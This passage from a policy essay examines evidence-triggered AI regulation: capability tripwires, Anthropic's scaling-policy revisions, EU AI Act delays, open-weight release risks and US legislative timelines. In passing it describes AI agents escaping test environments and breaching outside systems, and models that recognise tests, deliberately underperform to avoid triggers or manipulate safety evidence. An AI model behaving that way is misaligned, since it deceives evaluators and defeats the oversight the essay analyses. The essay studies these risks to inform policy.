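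### Four devices

A review date makes officials look at a rule again, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission to reassess the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year.

Under an expiry clause, a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. Europe's conditional drug authorisations work this way, and Romano wants the same for laws passed in a financial crisis. The clause puts pressure on whoever wants the rule to continue, which can be a drug company or the public.

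Delegated powers let an agency change a technical detail without a new law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can amend that figure itself. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, similarly favours definitions that governments can update quickly.

An if-then commitment requires a safeguard once a model is measured to have a given capability, before anyone has been hurt. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 report, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The newsletter Transformer describes his example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. The developer could release the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and would have to store the weights where terrorists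 were very unlikely to get them.

People who disagree about the danger can agree on such tripwires, because the duty begins only if the ability appears, and until then developers only have to make a plan and keep testing. Transformer argues that governments should make companies adopt and keep tripwire commitments but should not yet dictate their content, because too little is known about which abilities to test for. It also warns that if legislators start work only after a model crosses a tripwire, the law might take another 24 months.

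Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, would go further and have legislatures pass the conditional rules themselves. He objects that voluntary commitments do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and leave a public decision to private companies. His laws would tighten automatically as models became more powerful, for instance when a model reached a predetermined benchmark, although someone would have to choose the benchmark and the score. Developers would also know in advance which rules a new capability would trigger.

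### A complete trigger

An invented trigger for hacking ability shows how much a legislature would have to specify:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The share of 200 runs in which a model, without human help, takes control of a simulated company network that its developer has never seen |
| Who measures it | A government testing institute, with the model's refusals switched off |
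| Threshold | A true success rate of 10% |
| Margin for error | The duty begins at 13 successes, or 6.5% |
| Duty activated | The developer may give access only to vetted defenders, and must protect the weights to a named security standard |
| Deadline | 24 hours to restrict access; 30 days to meet the security standard or switch the model off |
| Condition for lifting it | Access: no successes in 200 new runs with the public safeguards on and testers trying to get round them. Security: models that anyone can download have the same ability |

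The margin for error matters because 200 runs give only an estimate of the true success rate. If the duty began at 20 successes, a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would fail to trigger it nearly half the time by chance. With the threshold at 13, that happens only about 3% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 5% triggers the duty about one time in five. No successes in the final 200 runs would put the true rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. These figures assume that the runs are independent.

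This margin does not cover testers who fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026), in a history of its safety policy, admits that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques for doing so. Tests in one area were also not designed to establish the safety buffer its policy promised, and the company said it could not yet predict such buffers with confidence. A legislature could allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level experts consider dangerous, although they may disagree about that level too.

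The rule would also need to specify when the test takes place. Testing just before public release would be too late for some dangers, because the 2026 breaches happened while developers were training or testing their models.

### What company thresholds have done

The longest record of if-then commitments comes from AI developers. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. GovAI says such policies became a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

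The commitment had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. The safeguards came before any known harm, as they should under an if-then commitment. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for such models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders.

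Anthropic had loosened other parts of the policy before. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would prevent rushed work. It also changed a threshold for autonomous abilities that had automatically required stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level did not need them, so reaching the threshold would now prompt only further evaluation. This conclusion may well have been right, and an adaptive policy has to be able to relax. The problem is that the company bound by the threshold also judged the evidence for changing it.

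In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may become less safe. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

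The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

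Anthropic's chief executive and another officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. The company's board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as risky. These are real checks, but everyone who can stop the model works for Anthropic or oversees it.

Critics took the revision as a broken promise. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter in a discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. That seems too strong, given the protections for Opus 4. But Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause before it had ever stopped a model, for a reason that was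 foreseeable in 2023. The company said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February. One, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

### Who decided to pause in 2026?

That freedom mattered more than the thresholds. After the breaches of summer 2026, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to its post *Path to Astra*, it also classified a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity under its own safety framework and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities.

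Anthropic's chief executive announced another delay on 30 November (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Mathur (*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects during the delay.

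| Response | What activated it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic protects Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out a dangerous ability | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, summer 2026 | Breaches of outside systems | Each company |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities, September 2026 | The Critical level in OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | No incident; Anthropic raised its own standard | Anthropic |

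The companies added safeguards in response to measured abilities, while the summer pauses followed incidents. The November delay had no outside trigger and has no fixed end. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend it "if we are not satisfied" by January. Outsiders have no test result to check that decision against.

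The delay does show that a company will sometimes put itself at a disadvantage without being forced to. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of a lead, and Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. But its shareholders now have a say in how long such restraint lasts.

Amodei also wants legislation. According to Mathur, his proposals would require risk assessments and independent tests, and would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable. Such a law would address the complaint in Anthropic's February policy, because domestic competitors would have to stop at the same point. It would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind. Unless the law also specified which results count as unacceptable, it would be more like a licence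 than a trigger.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has seen how quickly a legal category can become outdated. In its April 2021 draft of the AI Act, the Commission assumed that each AI system had a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, and set duties according to the risk of that purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on a model that could draft a poem, write software or discuss a diagnosis, so the model fit several risk categories or none. Legislators then added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

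They could do this fairly easily because the Act was still a draft. If it had already been in force, only the legislature could have made the change, because the Commission's delegated powers cover technical details and not the Act's basic definitions.

The next revision went in the other direction. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The proposal included a kind of trigger. The duties would have begun once the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other help for companies were ready, or on a final date at the latest. The law that took effect in July 2026 instead sets fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It took effect less than a week before the first of these duties would have applied.

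Missing standards are a reasonable ground for delay, since companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. But nobody had yet seen the high-risk duties work or fail, so the change involved little learning by McCray and colleagues' definition. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note in The Regulatory Review that commentators also saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the proposal.

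Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks postponing the EU's AI Act does not address the problem. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, he proposes writing thresholds into the Act, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies, above which the EU would have to revise it. Companies would report in a machine-readable format so that regulators could follow the Act's effects continuously. Schrepel considers the existing process for technical changes slow and often politicised, and he sees the Commission as a bottleneck.

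His proposal has the advantage that many incidents could lead to stricter rules and high costs to looser ones. But the numbers would be less reliable than they look. The count of reported incidents also depends on how much people use AI and how much companies report, and small companies would have a reason to overstate their costs. A threshold that triggered a review would therefore be safer than one that changed the duties automatically, because reviewers could check the figures first, although this would make the EU slower to act.

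### Gaming, pressure and the wrong danger

Once a measurement triggers a costly duty, those who must comply will try to influence the measurement. A developer could train a model to just below a computing threshold, or choose tests on which the model does badly. Anthropic warns in its policy that very capable models might themselves manipulate much of the evidence about their safety.

The government can make gaming harder by keeping the tests secret and running them itself, as in the invented trigger. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues found, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. The air-pollution reviews keep them separate even within the EPA. An AI law could likewise have one body run the tests and another impose the duties. None of this would stop a model from deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid setting off the trigger,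 so a result that doesn't set it off should count for less as models become better at recognising tests.

Pressure to move a threshold is harder to deal with, because some thresholds should move. The EPA relaxed some of its limits after reviewing the science, and Anthropic may have been right to change its autonomy threshold in 2024. A useful safeguard would require an independent body to publish the evidence for any change, and would prevent the change from applying to a model already being tested. Developers could still argue that a threshold was too low, but they could not get it relaxed for a product they were about to sell. A legislature could always repeal such a rule, as the history of the post-2008 banking laws suggests, but it would have to do so in public.

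A trigger for the wrong danger fails even if everyone is honest. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. The invented hacking trigger has a similar weakness. It might have kept a dangerous model from the public in 2026, but it would not have secured the test environments from which the agents escaped. It also measures whether a model can break into a network when told to, but the visa applications and the false police tip required no hacking.

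Aviation offers a partial answer because its planned adaptation does not require naming the danger in advance. The NTSB keeps teams ready to investigate any civil aviation accident, whatever the cause, and looks for patterns in near misses. By 2010 it had issued more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out over 80% of them, according to a congressional report that McCray and colleagues cite. Legislators who doubt their list of AI dangers could fund similar investigators now and add triggers as the investigators learn what to measure.

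## Can later rules reach a model whose weights are public?

A rule that takes effect after an incident is useful only if somebody can still change the product. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because its customers had no copy of the model. In the same month the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. If the developer of such a model later discovers a danger in it, its options are much weaker:

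| Response | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Change the model for every user at once | Publish a new version and ask people to switch |
| Restrict | Block accounts, or admit only vetted users | Ask people to stop |
| Log | Search records of how people have used it | Rely on what users choose to report |
| Withdraw | Switch it off | Take down the official download; other copies remain |

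Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities therefore creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

When a model's weights are public, losing the logs of its use matters as much as losing the ability to shut it down. Anthropic found its breaches of outside systems by searching transcripts, and nobody holds such transcripts for a model that strangers run on their own machines. A government that waits for evidence about an open-weight model will therefore have less evidence and fewer ways to act on it.

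Many users, though, value this permanence. AISI points out that no provider can change or discontinue a downloaded model, and that users can adapt it and run it without sending data to anyone. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight, and Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the episode increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. Abruptly restricting a closed model can therefore push some of its users towards models that no government can recall.

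### How much danger does a release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right thing to measure is marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and older tools. A model that gives the same advice as a search engine adds very little, however alarming the advice sounds. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

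1. Specify the threat, including who might attack whom and how.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Present evidence of what the open model adds.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, and that researchers often disagreed because they had studied different steps in assessing that risk. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still didn't compare open models systematically with the alternatives.

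AISI's tests make part of this comparison for hacking. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, so a criminal who already had Opus 4.6 would gain little skill by switching. But the criminal would escape Anthropic's monitoring and might also pay less. AISI also compared Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On tasks that both solved every time, it put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and real costs may differ, but an attacker who pays about a forty-fifth of the price can afford many more attempts, so comparing skill alone understates the marginal risk.

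Basing policy on marginal risk also has a weakness, because every release moves the baseline. Suppose each new open model increases the number of successful attacks by 10%. A regulator who judges each release separately might reasonably approve all of them, but after eight releases the number of attacks would have more than doubled. The regulator could see the total increase by also comparing each model with a fixed earlier date, but by the eighth release nobody could withdraw the first seven.

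### What became of the American plan to monitor?

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had to advise President Biden on whether to restrict open weights. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore recommended that the government not restrict open weights yet, but collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, while keeping the option of restricting some classes of weights later. According to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government would collect this evidence by encouraging standards and, if appropriate, compelling audits and disclosures.

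NTIA's plan is one of the clearest official plans for evidence-triggered regulation of AI, but the government has carried out only parts of it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's report in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tests leading open models, though apparently not as part of the plan. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still well behind the best closed American models.

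How such a finding would lead to a restriction is much less clear. In August 2026 the White House gave developers a framework for voluntary government tests before release. It covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities but not American open-weight ones, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Sources told American media that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how large a jump would trigger review.

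The exemption seems backwards, because the government will test only the models that a developer can still withdraw. It may do little harm for now, since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. But a developer could publish the first American open model that makes such a jump before the government decides to review it.

Officials have also been reluctant to act on Chinese models. In July the White House reportedly preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). By 18 November it had banned none and was considering whether to make American companies disclose which Chinese models they use (NDTV, *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*). The government may have held back because it judged the marginal risk to be low, which would be consistent with NTIA's advice. Without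 a published threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it made that judgement or hadn't made a decision.

### How much warning do closed models give?

The most capable models have so far been closed, so a dangerous ability usually appears first in a model that its developer can control. Society then has a chance to prepare before an open model gains the same ability.

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, by combining many tests of general ability, that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking, whereas open models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3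 six to seven months behind on hacking.

These estimates don't show a steady trend, and they depend on the test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which requires a model to plan and carry out a long series of steps. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it rests on fewer tests. It also cautions that its figures cannot be used to predict when open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models such as Mythos Preview made in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match it between August and November.

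The useful warning is shorter than the lag, because the lag is measured from the closed model's release. If its developer takes two months to discover the danger and tell anyone, defenders have two to five months left. Australia took five months after the breach of its Medicare portal to produce a plan for new rules. In the earlier example of organisations that repair 10% of their remaining vulnerable systems each month, about two-thirds of the systems would still be vulnerable after four months and almost half after seven. Developers can lengthen the warning by testing early and giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

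A legislature that starts drafting only when the danger appears in a closed model will therefore probably finish after an open model has caught up. Legislators could make much better use of the warning by putting a trigger into law beforehand. For example, once any closed model achieved a specified hacking result, the law could require hospitals' software suppliers to patch faster and developers to have their next open model tested before publishing it.

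### Decisions before release

An evidence-triggered rule can restrict a hosted model at any time, but it can stop an open-weight model from spreading only before the weights are published. For open-weight models, the rule therefore works much like a licence. Supporters of evidence-triggered rules might still accept this, because the restriction would apply only to models with a measured dangerous ability.

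A staged release delays the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights, so the developer can still decide to withhold them. The developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches what happens, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the latest closed models. The tests addressed the right question, but neither institute could have made Moonshot wait if the model had proved more capable, and eleven days is very little time to learn from its use.

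*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release, in which developers have to demonstrate more safety to justify more openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests exempting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, on the condition that they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after it passes an independent risk evaluation. A schedule could also keep open releases a set time behind the most advanced models, so that defenders would know how long they had to prepare.

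Observing a hosted model cannot show what people will do with a modified copy, so tests before publication need to cover the model with its safeguards removed as well as the version the developer intends to release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would scale testing and oversight to the model's ability, with the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for any open model that surpassed the closed ones. This is sensible because such a model would come with no warning period. But models can recognise tests, so even a thorough evaluation could miss a problem that nobody could later correct.

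The alternative is to build safeguards that survive modification, which ordinary ones do not. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and that safeguards hardly impeded its own tests of recent open models.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because users cannot uncover knowledge that the model never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats before training a fairly small model. The model was much more resistant to later attempts to teach it the subject than models with safeguards added at the end, and its other abilities were not noticeably worse. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, and a determined group with enough data and computing power could presumably teach it more.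 Filtering also suits biological threats better than hacking, because a developer can leave out specialised biology without much harm to an ordinary product, whereas hacking draws on the same knowledge as programming, one of the main things customers want.

In the United States, any rule that requires permission to publish weights may also conflict with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech and recommends building free-speech protections into a licensing system either way.

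### What still works after release

Once a model's weights are public, a government can still regulate the companies that help people find and run it. This works better for the largest models. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, which would fill about two terabytes of memory at one byte each, so most users have to rent the hardware to run it. NTIA said in 2024 that legal requests to take models down also work better for large and heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

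The law could require cloud providers to log the use of certain open models, watch for attacks and stop offering a model after a specified finding. That would restore most of the controls in the hosted column of the table above, but only for copies on regulated servers. A criminal could still rent computers in another country or run a smaller model at home. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

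The US government has begun to use data centres in this way to limit Chinese access to computing power. A rule of November 2026 restricts the export of advanced chips to data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters are supposed to keep records of how those data centres check their customers. The rule doesn't address the misuse of open models, but a law on misuse could build on the same checks.

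Liability can reach the businesses that deploy an open model, even if its developer is abroad or has no money. Airbnb, for instance, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, NDTV reports. Such a company is easy to identify and can pay damages, so it has a reason to test the model and add its own safeguards. The disclosure requirement the administration is considering would help victims find out which model was involved, although officials see it mainly as a way to discourage reliance on China. Neither measure does much about someone who downloads a model to attack others.

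Resilience is the one remedy that works against every copy, and open models can contribute to it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

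### If another country publishes

Opponents of restrictions argue that a government cannot stop an ability from spreading if developers elsewhere publish it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made this argument in June against restricting a single closed model. "Moot" seems too strong, since the tests of Kimi K3 a month later still showed a significant gap.

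Restricting a country's open releases delays public access to a capability only until a foreign developer releases a comparable open model. If a country holds back the leading open model and the best foreign one is two months behind, the delay is about two months. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so restricting American ones would currently cause almost no delay, while a Chinese restriction could cause a longer one.

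Restricting open-weight models could also have costs. Brookings published an argument that policies impeding American open-weight models would be the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that open weights let more people use, inspect and control the technology. The Decoder notes that most of the signatories, who include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have business interests in open models. It also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI was privately lobbying to restrict the Chinese ones. These interests are a reason to want independent estimates of the benefits as well as the risks, though they don't refute the argument for open weights.

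The assumption that China will keep publishing model weights is also less secure than it was. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, wrote in August that President Xi Jinping had endorsed openness and called for security and control in the same speech, and that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed controls on AI exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights of any model that has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, adds that the draft would ban the export of AI with powerful abilities to attack computer systems.

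The commerce ministry cited the risk that criminals or other groups would attack critical infrastructure, much the same worry that led Washington to restrict Mythos 5. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports of open-source AI would be streamlined, for example through automatic licences. Colville thinks it is unclear whether the system would amount to more than extra paperwork.

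The draft exempts technology that is already public, since requiring a licence could not undo its release. As ChinaTalk points out, this gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

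## Can such a regime act in time if failure is fast or hidden?

Rules take time to write, and developers can change their models a great deal before the rules apply. California took about 23 months to get a frontier AI law, counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Nearly eight of those months passed before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

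The usual yardstick for how much models change in such a period is METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later in 2026 AISI and Anthropic both put the doubling time at about four months. At those rates, the tasks would lengthen as follows while a government responded:

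| Response | Time taken | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 1047 introduced to SB 53 in force | 23 months | 10 times | 50 times | 220 times |
| Congress: first draft to first rules due, if the FRONTIER Act passes at the end of 2026 | 13 months | 3.6 times | 9 times | 21 times |
| Federal guidance after the Hugging Face breach | 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |

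These figures measure ability, mostly at well-defined software tasks, rather than danger. A model that can do tasks 50 times as long is not 50 times as dangerous, because danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets defend themselves. The time horizon is also reaching its limit as a measure of ability, since METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

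Some laws also become outdated faster than others. A duty to report break-ins applies equally to a model that works for a minute and one that works for a week, but a fixed test score or computing threshold can become outdated within a year. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach because of how legislators had defined an incident, and they could have written the same definition even if they had acted faster.

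### Six months in Congress

The main federal attempt began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build models. These duties and the limit on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

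Three years is short for a statute, but if task length doubles every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time. The rules would therefore need revising before they expired to stay current. The draft had a better default than most expiry clauses, because if Congress failed to renew it, the states would get their powers back when the federal duties ended.

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because it covered so many subjects that up to eight committees would have had to consider it. They introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

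By then the full House had not voted on any part of the package. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, complained that Congress was waiting for documented harm before acting, as it had with social media.

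In November the Democrats won both houses. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and some Republicans hope to pass theirs before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December. She had published an outline but no text. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

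Some of this rewriting reflects what legislators learned during the year. Much of the delay, though, comes from committee boundaries, the dispute over state laws and a change of majority, none of which better evidence about AI would remove. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to keep the timing and scope of any law uncertain. Even if Congress passed the July version on the last day of 2026, the government would have another 180 days to write the main rules.

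### Guidance and emergency orders

Federal agencies moved faster when they did not need a law. They published practices for handling incidents on 16 October, about three months after the Hugging Face breach. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes these as the federal government's most detailed advice so far on securing the isolated environments where developers test models. In early December, CISA issued further guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents more quickly, as *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports.

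Agencies can publish guidance quickly partly because it is voluntary. Voluntary guidance is enough when developers want to prevent a failure and lack only a method, but it does little about a company that would rather not spend money on prevention. Speed is not guaranteed either. MeriTalk reports that NIST's wider plan for incident guidance has no deadlines.

An emergency order is fast and binding. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

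The government saved time by leaving out most of the usual checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as a secret letter whose legal basis was "novel and uncertain". For example, the government cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries but applied the order to foreign nationals from everywhere. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and by 1 July the government had lifted the controls, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

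The FRONTIER Act would still let the government act quickly but would add scrutiny afterwards. Under the July version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Every order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

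This seems a much better design than the June letter, because officials can act before they have a full case but must present one soon afterwards. However, its threshold is high. The bill defines catastrophic risk more or less as the state laws do, so the breach of Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would probably not have justified an order.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. This bill has a different gap, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. In that breach, OpenAI's agents were in a test, and one of the models was unreleased.

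### Four kinds of failure

How well a regime copes with a failure depends on how quickly the failure does damage compared with how quickly the regime can respond. It also depends on whether the people who could stop the failure can see it, because an emergency power is useful only if somebody knows there is an emergency.

| Failure | Invented example | What works | What mostly doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
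| Slow and visible | A medical chatbot now and then gives patients dangerous advice | Lawsuits, sector regulators, ordinary laws | Emergency orders |
| Fast and visible | Criminals use a model to shut down dozens of hospitals in a weekend | Triggers set in advance, emergency orders, backups | New laws; lawsuits, except as a deterrent |
| Slow and hidden | Chatbots gradually weaken some users' judgement | Audits, routine measurement, scheduled reviews | Incident reports, lawsuits |
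| Fast and hidden | A model that passed its tests abuses its access to many companies' systems at once | Limits on access before use, isolation, resilience | Anything that waits for a report |

Waiting for evidence works best when failure is slow and visible. Victims then know what happened and whom to sue, and a legislature that takes two years to act still prevents most of the harm. Even so, if a chatbot injures 100 people a month, a 23-month lag means 2,300 injuries before the law takes effect.

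When a failure is fast but visible, people have to make the important decisions beforehand. A hospital needs backups before an attack, and an official needs to already have the legal power to order the model switched off. It can also be hard to know what to switch off. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov, so responders also need a way to cancel the agent's credentials. Isolating computers and cancelling credentials don't work against an open-weight model running on the attackers' own machines.

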